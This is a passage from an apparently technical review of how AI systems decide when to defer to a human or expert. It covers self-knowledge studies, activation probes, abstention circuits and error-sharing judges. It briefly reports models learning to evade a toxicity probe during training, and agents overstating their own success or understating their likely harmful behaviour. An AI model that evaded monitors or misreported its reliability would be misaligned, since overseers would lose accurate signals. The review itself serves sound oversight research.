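Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, √T, that applies when one action has almost all of the normalised score. With 10,000 cases, that action's share must be 99% on every case. An expert's share can never exceed one half, because the class probabilities alone add up to 1 and an expert's score is at most 1. The condition can therefore hold only if some label is almost certain and every available expert is nearly useless, so the faster rate applies only to streams on which the system should never defer. Dang and colleagues describe the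 condition as a theoretical regime and don't claim that their experiments satisfy it.

Those experiments used 100,000 news articles in four categories and three simulated experts whose specialities shifted over time. The system kept sending articles to experts who were likely to get them right, although it used a different update rule from the one in the proofs. The theory also requires linear scores and inputs that do not depend on the system's choices. An agent does not meet the second requirement because its actions affect its later inputs.

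### What a self-judging model can claim

A different guarantee applies when the model itself decides whether to defer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's theorem shows that the cost-based cutoff is optimal if the estimate of the model's accuracy is right, whether that estimate comes from the model or from a separate component. If the expert can also be wrong, the model needs a correct estimate of the expert's accuracy as well.

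Calibration alone doesn't guarantee good decisions, since a calibrated score may not separate right answers from wrong ones, and no theorem guarantees even calibration for a deployed language model. Ni and colleagues' result comes closest, since language models also begin by minimising cross-entropy. But reaching the minimum over all functions would make a model accurate about which token comes next in its training text, not about whether a proposed command will break a server. Later training optimises for other goals and can distort the probabilities. Mao and colleagues likewise object that confidence-based methods in general may fail when the predictor isn't calibrated, which is often the case.

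The claim at least weakens gradually, because by Shaikh's regret bound a small average error in the estimate can cause only a small extra loss. It is also easier to check than a consistency theorem. An operator can collect a model's stated confidences on past cases and count how often it was right, whereas nobody can measure how far a surrogate loss is from its minimum over all functions. But the check requires the model to state its confidence as a number, which a model that simply acts or asks doesn't do.

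## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider does

The acting model has more information for judging its own work only if it has access to signs of its errors that an outside predictor lacks. Researchers call this privileged access. Good calibration doesn't show that a model has such access, because a model that is less confident on hard questions may only be recognising that they are hard, which another model could also do.

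A valid test therefore has to compare the model with an outsider. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which a model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its internal activations. The model's success looked like introspection, but a simple classifier that saw only the input did as well or better. In another version, the labels were unrelated to the text's meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. Singh and colleagues also argue that real introspection requires a model to represent its own states as such. An operator can ignore that condition, because extra information about errors would be useful whatever mechanism produced it.

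### Two models predicting each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compared how well a model predicts its own correctness with how well another model predicts it. Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned each model to predict whether its own answers were right and, separately, whether the other model's were. The confidence score was the probability of the word "yes" when they asked whether the named model would be right.

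In one version, the predictor saw only the question, so it couldn't gain from knowing more facts and checking the answer. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These two figures say little by themselves, because Llama gets 78.3% of the questions right and a predictor that always said "yes" would do about as well. AUROC doesn't reward that strategy, and it also shows no advantage for Llama:

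| Model whose answers are predicted | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen is the better predictor in every comparison, probably because it is the stronger model (it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly). Averaging over both models cancels this difference in ability. When they see only the question, the models score 0.755 on themselves and 0.743 on each other. When they also see the answer, they score 0.813 on themselves and 0.830 on each other. The same calculation for the paper's smaller models puts self-prediction ahead by 0.01 or less without the answer and behind by about 0.01 with it. These differences may be noise. If they are real, a model is very slightly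 better than another model at predicting whether it will answer correctly, but worse at judging an answer it has already given.

Xiao and colleagues also tested five models without any fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, and it was worse at predicting itself (0.794) than at predicting any of the others (0.819 to 0.844).

### Learning from other models' mistakes

A separate predictor can also learn from the records of many models. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the pooled results of eight models, telling it which model had produced each answer. On average, this generalized correctness model beat eight predictors, each trained on a single model's record, by 2.2 percentage points of accuracy and 0.041 of AUROC. It even predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on its own record (0.867 against 0.835).

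With the error rate among answered questions held at 5%, the generalized model allowed Llama3-70B to answer 30.0 percentage points more of the questions than Llama's own confidence did. However, this compares a trained outsider with an untrained self-judgement whose AUROC was only 0.584. The generalized model's lead over a predictor trained only on Llama's record was 10.8 points. After training on its own answers, Llama3-70B reached an AUROC of 0.788, much closer to the generalized model's 0.849.

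Much of the generalized model's skill seems to be ordinary fact-checking. In a version given the question and the chosen option, removing the name of the answering model lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Part of the rest arises because the same questions tend to be hard for different language models.

The ranking also transferred to new questions better than the probabilities did. On TriviaQA, the generalized model trained on MMLU ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its average calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for that predictor. Recalibrating it on 5% of the new dataset reduced the error to 0.031. An operator who calculates a cutoff from costs would need to recalibrate the model before using it on a new kind of task.

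### How agreement hides private knowledge

Because the same questions are hard for different models, comparing a model with an outsider can miss private knowledge that the model has. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) studied this with probes that use a model's activations on a question to predict whether its answer will be right. For each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the study compared a probe on the model's own activations with probes on other models' activations.

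On full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage in predicting its errors. Gemma-2-9B was a partial exception on factual questions. But its activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models' errors, so they may simply have carried more information about the questions.

Llama and Qwen were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. Suppose that Llama's activations revealed only whether Llama would be right, but did so perfectly. On the factual questions, that signal would correctly predict whether Qwen was right about 80% of the time, although it contains no information about Qwen. A probe on Qwen's activations could use information that outsiders lack and still predict Qwen's results no better.

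Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the data but tested them only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On these questions, information in Llama's activations about its own success no longer helps predict Qwen's. On factual recall, probes on a model's own activations did better than outside probes on all three datasets, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. On mathematics, they had no advantage, and the outside probes often did better.

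The advantage on factual questions appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers. This fits the idea that the advantage reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact. Whether a model has stored a particular date depends on its own training, but an outsider can see much of what makes a mathematics problem hard from the problem itself.

Five percent of the remaining distance is small. In a follow-up that added a larger model as a possible outsider, the AUROC gaps for the original three models were 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 from its own activations and 0.50, which is no better than guessing, from the best outsider's.

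The test also favours the model's own probe. On a disagreement question, any signal about the outsider's own success misleads the outside probe, which may explain part of the gap. The result is still evidence for private signals, because a gap could not arise this way if every model's activations held only public information about the question, but it probably overstates how useful those signals are. Operators also can't identify the disagreement questions in advance, because that requires knowing which answers are right, so the full test sets are a better guide to all the questions a system receives.

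### Knowing one's behaviour and knowing one's correctness

Much of the evidence on self-knowledge concerns whether a model can predict what it will do, not whether it will be right. A model might know that it would answer "1987" every time without knowing that the date is wrong. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) benchmarks the two as separate tasks. The cost formula requires predictions of correctness, but predictions of behaviour are useful when an operator wants to know in advance whether an agent would stop and ask before a risky step.

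The best recent evidence that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two details. Among the strongest models from each family, the model's own explanation removed 30% to 36% of the predictors' errors, while an explanation by an outside model that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%. The advantage of self-explanations was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in every family, so most of the benefit came from having a good explanation, whoever wrote it. For 5% to 15% of self-explanations, every predictor was wrong.

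Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, came to a more negative conclusion. They measured how often models did things such as abandoning a correct answer under pushback, across many situations, and asked the models to predict those rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
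|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own past behaviour | 0.19 |
| An outside model, shown the same past behaviour | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |

A model's description of itself was therefore mostly a description of AI assistants as a group. The one difference when models were asked about "you" was that those working from a description predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. An agent's statement that it would ask before deleting a database is weak evidence that it will ask.

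The two studies can both be right because they asked about different things. Mayne and colleagues asked about a decision the model had just made and tested the explanation on a nearly identical case, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation behind a single response contains the properties of that response but not the model's general tendencies. Even in Mayne and colleagues' study, which was more favourable to self-knowledge, the part that only the model could supply was small.

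Experiments that train models to predict behaviour have also produced mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a response. Each model learned to predict both its own responses and the other's, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own. Zeng and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for self-prediction, although one pair of models predicted their own behaviour better. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence as mixed, and includes an earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did.

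### Consequences for the designs

These results show that, on questions with checkable answers, a separate rejector doesn't need to be the acting model or a copy of it. A stronger model with a good record of past errors is usually the better choice. Post-hoc rules go out of date when the acting model changes, and pooling records reduces this problem. The generalized model was not trained on any results from Phi-3-mini, yet it predicted that model's correctness better than a predictor trained on them (0.876 against 0.853).

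A predictor that covers many models could also estimate the expert's accuracy when the expert is another language model, though Xiao and colleagues didn't test this. The expert wouldn't have answered yet, so the predictor would have to rely on the question alone, which is harder than judging an existing answer.

A probe on the acting model's activations is the method most likely to detect information about the model's errors that an outsider lacks, but the evidence for this is limited to factual recall. In mathematics, a developer who can't read those activations may be able to predict the errors just as well from another model's activations.

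Self-judgement still has practical advantages, and it can improve greatly when a model trains on its own graded answers, as Llama3-70B did. Where training isn't possible, a developer can put graded past cases in the prompt. Given the five most similar cases, Qwen3-32B predicted whether Gemma3-27B's answers were correct with 83.3% accuracy, up from 80.7%, though the smaller Qwen3-8B barely improved.

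### Long tasks and the agent's working history

None of the correctness comparisons above involves a long agent task, where the acting model also has a history of commands, error messages and abandoned attempts. That history is mostly text, which an operator can give to another model. A copy of the acting model that reads exactly the same text will compute essentially the same activations. So the history gives the acting model an advantage over its copy only if the copy sees less of it, for example because the system hides the agent's reasoning. Whether a different model would interpret the history equally well is an open question.

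Seeing more of an attempt doesn't reliably improve judgement of whether it will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected models' estimates of success on 100 difficult coding tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its finished patches a 73% chance of being correct, but only 35% were. For all three models tested, estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after seeing the patch, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell further on tasks the model went on to solve than on those it failed.

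*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), which tests agents on tasks in a physical or simulated environment, is somewhat more encouraging. Forecasts of the final result became more accurate as the work went on, partly because there was less left to predict, but all eight models were still overconfident.

In Kaddour and colleagues' main experiments, the estimator always shared the agent's underlying model, so the results don't show whether an outsider would have made better estimates from the same history. A direct test would stop agents built on two different models at the same points in their tasks, give both models both transcripts, and compare how well each predicts its own success and the other's. It would need two versions, with and without the agents' private reasoning in the transcripts.

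## Reading the model's internal states instead of asking it

A probe lets software outside the acting model decide when to defer, using evidence from the model's internal states. As a language model processes and generates text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. The probe uses one of these lists to estimate whether the model's answer is right, and the operator's software compares that estimate with a cutoff. This works without retraining the model or prompting it to report its uncertainty.

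### Building a probe

A developer runs the model on tasks with checkable results, recording its activations and whether it succeeded each time. The developer also has to choose which layer and token to read. Activations at the last token of the prompt reflect only the question, but reading them there lets the system defer before the model writes anything. Activations recorded after the answer also reflect what the model wrote, and *HARISSA* (2026), a study of models that run on a user's own device, found that they predicted correctness better. Reading early may work especially poorly with models that reason at length, since *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that success became harder to predict from the prompt's activations as models did more computation before answering.

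The classifier is usually a logistic regression. With activations h₁ to h_n, it computes

probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁h₁ + … + w_nh_n)))

and training picks the weights w and the constant b that best fit the recorded outcomes. The main danger is overfitting, because there are often more activations than cases. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* had 444 programming tasks and 2,560 activations per task at each layer. It compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, keeping 95% of their variance, and penalised large weights. The choice of layer can overfit too, since trying eight layers and reporting the best test score gives a figure that is too high. The study therefore chose the layer using only the training tasks, tested the result on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for 50 random splits. The study's AUROC of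 0.881 is the average over these splits.

Prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.657, so to rule out length as the explanation, the study subtracted from each activation the part that length could predict. The AUROC was still 0.842.

The developer then checks the probe's probabilities on cases held back from training, because they depend on how often the model failed in the training data. In the coding study, the model failed 60% of the tasks, so the probe would probably predict too many failures on easier work. If the probabilities are accurate, the operator can use the cost formula to set the cutoff.

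Another option is to choose cutoffs that limit false alarms. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to stop agents that were likely to fail, while letting a chosen share (such as 90%) of the runs that would have succeeded continue to the end. An operator could use the same alarm to call a human. False alarms add up when the system checks an agent several times. If two checks each pass 98% of good runs, together they pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones.

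To certify the whole sequence, the developer fixes the cutoffs and tests them on new runs. If the true pass rate for successful runs is ρ, the chance that all n successful test runs pass is ρⁿ, so 95% confidence requires ρⁿ to be at most 0.05. Even if every successful test run passes, the developer therefore needs at least 59 of them to certify a pass rate of at least 95%, and at least 299 to certify 99%, however good the probe is.

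### Difficulty or error

A high AUROC may show only that a probe recognises hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt only by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.5 among attempts at the same task, because those all get the same score.

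The code-correctness probe's results don't rule this out, because the data contain only one first attempt per task, and controlling for prompt length doesn't control for difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues note that an earlier predictor reached 0.841 on another coding benchmark using only properties of the task. Predictors without access to the model's internal states again do worse on factual questions. In *HARISSA*, a classifier that read only the question had an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of reasoning problems but 0.53 on medical ones.

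*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tried to separate difficulty from error. The acting model was Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter "looped" model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Most of the questions were synthetic logic problems. In the first test, the probe read the model's reasoning up to the line with the final answer. When the system kept the 70% of answers that scored highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers only by surface features such as length and token probabilities, which is about a third fewer errors. However, the model had often stated its conclusion before the final line, so the probe was partly checking a finished answer.

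Kirin then read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second, harder set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.683. Token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, reached 0.681 without any activations. Combining all three gave 0.734, but the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

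Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty fixed. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, so it was detecting more than difficulty. It may have been detecting how early an answer reached a conclusion. Wrong answers usually did so sooner than right ones, and in the pairs where they didn't, the probe performed close to chance. A language model that Kirin trained to read the same 48 tokens as ordinary text did about as well as the probe. On school mathematics problems, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of pairs, which could be chance.

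The early signal is also weak for agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two open-weight models after one, three, five and ten turns on coding tasks that each model had attempted ten times. Among attempts at the same task, the probes' average AUROC was 0.51 for both models. When all tasks were pooled, three simple measures of how long the run had been up to that point outperformed the best probe at every checkpoint for one of the models. The code repository the agent was working in, however, could be identified almost perfectly from the activations.

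Ruan and colleagues report much better early predictions for small models in a crafting game and a simulated shop, with an AUROC as high as 0.86 after the first round. They pooled attempts at different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of this. Model size may also contribute, since Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found across 17 models that weaker agents' failures were easier to predict from their behaviour.

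A difficulty signal can help an operator decide whether to give a task to an agent, as long as the expert does better than the agent on hard tasks. Interrupting a run partway through requires evidence about that run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early is worthwhile only when the AUROC within a task reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. That figure doesn't apply to escalation, because a stopped run in their simulation frees computation for other tasks, while calling a human has different benefits and drawbacks.

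### What the model registers after answering

After a model writes an answer, its activations can contain evidence about the answer's correctness that the token probabilities lack. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing recall with recognition. When a model writes its most probable answer, the token probabilities necessarily favour that answer, whether or not it is correct. Once the answer is in the text, the model can compare it with the question, much as a person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

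Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, stated its confidence, and later judged whether each answer was correct. It got 75.5% right. It approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. If a system deferred every question whose answer the model rejected, it would defer about 9% of the questions, and the model's answers to about five in six of those would be wrong. But the error rate would fall only from 24.5% for all answers to about 18% for the remaining ones.

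The probe read the activations at the line break after the answer, before the model reached the instruction to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.958 whether the model would reject its answer. A predictor based on stated confidence and token probabilities scored 0.715.

The probe predicted the model's verdict, including its mistaken approvals, so the model has largely formed its evaluation before anyone asks for it. Its stated confidence conveys only part of that evaluation. But the figure doesn't show that a probe would catch the errors the model approves.

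The same activations held a little information about whether a second attempt would succeed, which could help a system choose between retrying and deferring. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, the probe predicted which changes would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while predictions based on the model's outputs were no better than guessing.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model can use this signal. They replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, which almost eliminated the model's ability to detect its errors. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability.

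### Why the model answers anyway

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to see how they decide between answering and abstaining. Half of their questions had no answer, for instance because the accompanying passage lacked the necessary information. Just before the model writes its first token, they compute

margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

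where an abstaining token is one that begins a phrase such as "I don't know". If the margin is zero or more, the model prefers to answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin is a constant plus the sum of contributions from the model's components (its attention heads and feed-forward layers). To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, with added pressure either to keep every gate open or to close it. The components whose gates resisted this pressure make up the commit-abstain circuit, about 5% of a typical model's components.

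Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that favour abstaining tended to act later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier preference for answering. On average, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more.

A model can therefore contain a usable signal to abstain and still answer confidently, because only the total of the contributions determines what it writes. Suppose some components contribute +6 towards answering one question and others contribute −3, while on a second question the contributions are +3 and 0. The margin is +3 in both cases, so the model answers both questions, even though the first produced a strong signal to abstain. A classifier that reads the contributions separately can distinguish the two questions.

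Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to do this. It made the right choice on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the model's own margin did. A same-sized set of components from outside the circuit gave much worse results. Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Their figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered anyway fell only from about 30% to 25%, even though this is the error the circuit is meant to explain. The average gain was only 6.9 points on two datasets the network had not trained on. The study doesn't address wrong answers to answerable questions.

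A similar gap appears when a model decides whether to use a tool, which is a form of deferral to another system. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary if the model failed without it. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted whether a tool was necessary with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Some of what the probes detected must be visible in the question itself, since multiplying numbers in the trillions plainly calls for a calculator.

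The models themselves used tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly also suppressed calls they needed. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason about the choice first reduced its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described tool calls instead of making them.

Sun and colleagues got better results by using a probe to decide whether the model needed a tool. Their software began the model's reply with a sentence stating the decision, and the model continued from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and reduced accuracy by 1.7%. An operator can adjust the balance between the two by changing the probe's cutoff score.

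A confident reply is therefore poor evidence that the model had no internal sign of trouble, so it is worth reading the activations when they are available. The case for giving up on self-judgement altogether is weaker, because training can change how a model acts on these signs.

### Reading the judgement or training it in

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared reading a judgement from the activations with asking for it and with training it into the model. Qwen2.5-7B had to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. Their reader is simpler than a logistic regression. It takes the difference between the average activations for answerable and unanswerable questions, and scores a new question by how far its activations lie in that direction. The table shows average accuracy over four datasets:

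| Method | Tested on the dataset used for fitting | Tested on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model, with no fitting | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Reading the activations | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Training a small network that edits the activations | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Training an update to the weights (LoRA) | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Training the judgement into the model's weights worked best on familiar data, but on new data it did worse than asking the model. Reading the model's internal states kept most of its accuracy on new data. Its advantage over asking varied, and on SQuAD 2.0, a standard set of reading questions, reading and asking both scored 85.6%. The test also made it easy to apply the reading method to new data, because exactly half the questions in every dataset were unanswerable and the median score could serve as the cutoff without new labels, whereas operators seldom know what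 proportion of questions are unanswerable.

Changing a model can also make scores read from its internal states less accurate. Steering adds vectors to a model's activations while it runs, in this case to improve its answers to reasoning questions, and it changed the same activations that the answerability score depends on. On a dataset that neither the steering nor the score had been fitted to, steering lowered the score's AUROC from 0.919 to 0.836 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.016 in the 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. On the reasoning dataset used for training, a LoRA update lowered the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.811 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but did not lower it in a 3-billion-parameter model.

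An operator can avoid the problem by running the model twice, once with steering for the answer and once without it for the score, but this doubles the computation. Luo, He and colleagues instead trained a small network to reconstruct the unsteered activations from the steered ones. Training it requires no labels, and using it raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.888, recovering a little over 60% of the loss.

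### Keeping a probe reliable

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which usually means having the weights. An operator who uses a closed model through a commercial interface depends on the vendor to run the probe.

The probe also depends on its training data. Ruan and colleagues warn that if the incoming tasks change, the developer needs newly labelled runs to refit the probe, reset its cutoffs and renew any guarantee. The probe needs at least to be retested on a new version of the model, though closely related versions can sometimes share one. Kirin trained probes to rank candidate answers by quality, and they worked almost as well on two related versions of the model as probes trained on those versions. But when Kirin used the ranking probes to predict which of a model's own answers were correct, their AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than guessing. That test had only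 16 questions, but it suggests that a small change in the model may affect a probe less than a change in what the probe is used to predict.

A probe may also add little if the operator has enough compute to sample several answers. Kirin built a baseline from the agreement among four finished answers to each question, their length and token probabilities, and features of the question. Adding the 48-token probe's score to this baseline made no measurable difference to which answers the system should accept. The probe's remaining advantage is that it needs only the beginning of one answer, so its score is available sooner and requires much less computation.

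It is less clear whether a probe stays accurate when it is used to train the model. If a developer rewards a model for activations that the probe scores well, the model can learn to change its activations without improving its answers. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) studied this with toxicity probes in a 1-billion-parameter model. When the probe's score was a penalty in the training loss, the model partly learned to evade the probe. The results were more promising when the model learned from preferences between responses. A developer can notice when a toxicity probe stops working because toxicity is easy to see in the output, but someone has to check the answers to notice that a probe for factual errors has stopped working.

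Using a probe only to decide when to defer doesn't put the model under this pressure. The pressure returns if the model is later trained with the probe on and rewarded for finishing tasks without being stopped.

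## Errors shared by the acting model and its judge

A system can use a judge instead of a probe to decide when to defer. The judge is a model that accepts or rejects the finished answer, and the system defers to an expert when the judge rejects it. The judge may be a different model or the acting model in a second call. Either way, a wrong answer that the judge accepts never reaches the expert.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Solving an equation can take several steps, but checking a proposed root only requires substituting it back in. For many questions about facts or images, checking is no easier. To check whether an X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, the judge has to read the X-ray, which is the task the acting model has just got wrong. If the acting model erred because it lacked knowledge that the judge also lacks, the judge will probably accept the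 answer. Because most answers are right, such a judge can be accurate on average and still miss most of the errors.

### Models checking their own answers

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five sets of medical questions to six small open-weight models that take both images and text. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, close to the 68% that Gemma 3 27B approved in the trivia experiment. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected right ones.

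A lenient judge would accept many wrong answers no matter which model gave them. Jin and colleagues therefore had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model had written them. Their analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70% to 89% of its own.

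The models also favoured their own right answers, so part of this effect is a general preference for their own output. In a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2 to 12), although in two of the six models it was stronger for right answers.

Even when the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it, and only about 8% were correct.

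The 71% figure isn't a general rate for language models, since in a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on everyday images than on medical ones. On the medical questions, errors usually persisted even when Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds, with the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started out wrong ended up wrong and accepted, and no more than 6% ended up correct.

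### How much a second check adds

Suppose the acting model makes 100 errors and a judge misses 71 of them. The operator adds a second judge with the same miss rate and defers a case if either judge rejects the answer. If the judges' misses are independent, the second misses 71% of those 71 errors, so about 50 get past both. If the second judge misses the same errors as the first, all 71 still get through.

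Real judges fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

share of errors that both judges miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If both miss rates are 71% and ρ is 0.3, about 57 errors remain.

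In this example, improving the second judge's accuracy removes more errors than making it more independent. With a correlation of 0.36 and a miss rate of 71%, about 58 errors remain. Lowering only the correlation, to 0.26, leaves about 56, while lowering only the miss rate, to 61%, leaves about 51.

An operator needs cases with known answers to measure ρ. Gorbett and colleagues also offer a partial test that works without known answers. Each judge sees a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both statements, they must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of shared error, but it misses every case where both judges accept the false statement and reject the true one. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but the test could prove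 only 2% to 11% of them false.

### A fresh context

The cheapest way to seek independence is to give the acting model's answer to the same model in a new conversation, where nothing marks the answer as its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, shows why this might help. Tsui placed identical errors either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, and measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is

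1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message, but from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without special training in reasoning. These models therefore had the knowledge to correct many of the errors they left in place.

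Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to instruction datasets, which typically contain almost no examples of a writer noticing and correcting a mistake. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, so the problem is probably smaller in recent systems. Every test item contained an error, however, so these results don't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

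The 64.5% figure also comes from planted errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest, and neither a new conversation nor a cue can supply that knowledge. Jin and colleagues' models already judged in new conversations with authorship hidden, and they still favoured their own errors.

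*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a model's reviews of its own work in the original conversation with its reviews in a new one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, which Claude then tried to find. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that matched a planted error. Reviews in a new conversation scored 28.6% and reviews in the original conversation 27.1%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The reviewer in the new conversation also didn't see the original request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting a new conversation.

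### A different model

The evidence for using a different model as the judge comes mainly from *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025). They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured the gain from a judge as the accuracy of the answers it accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the judge came from a different model family and smallest when a model judged itself. The more the judge's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

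Training in reasoning widened this gap by making models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at judging answers from other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check finds less. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 family's solutions.

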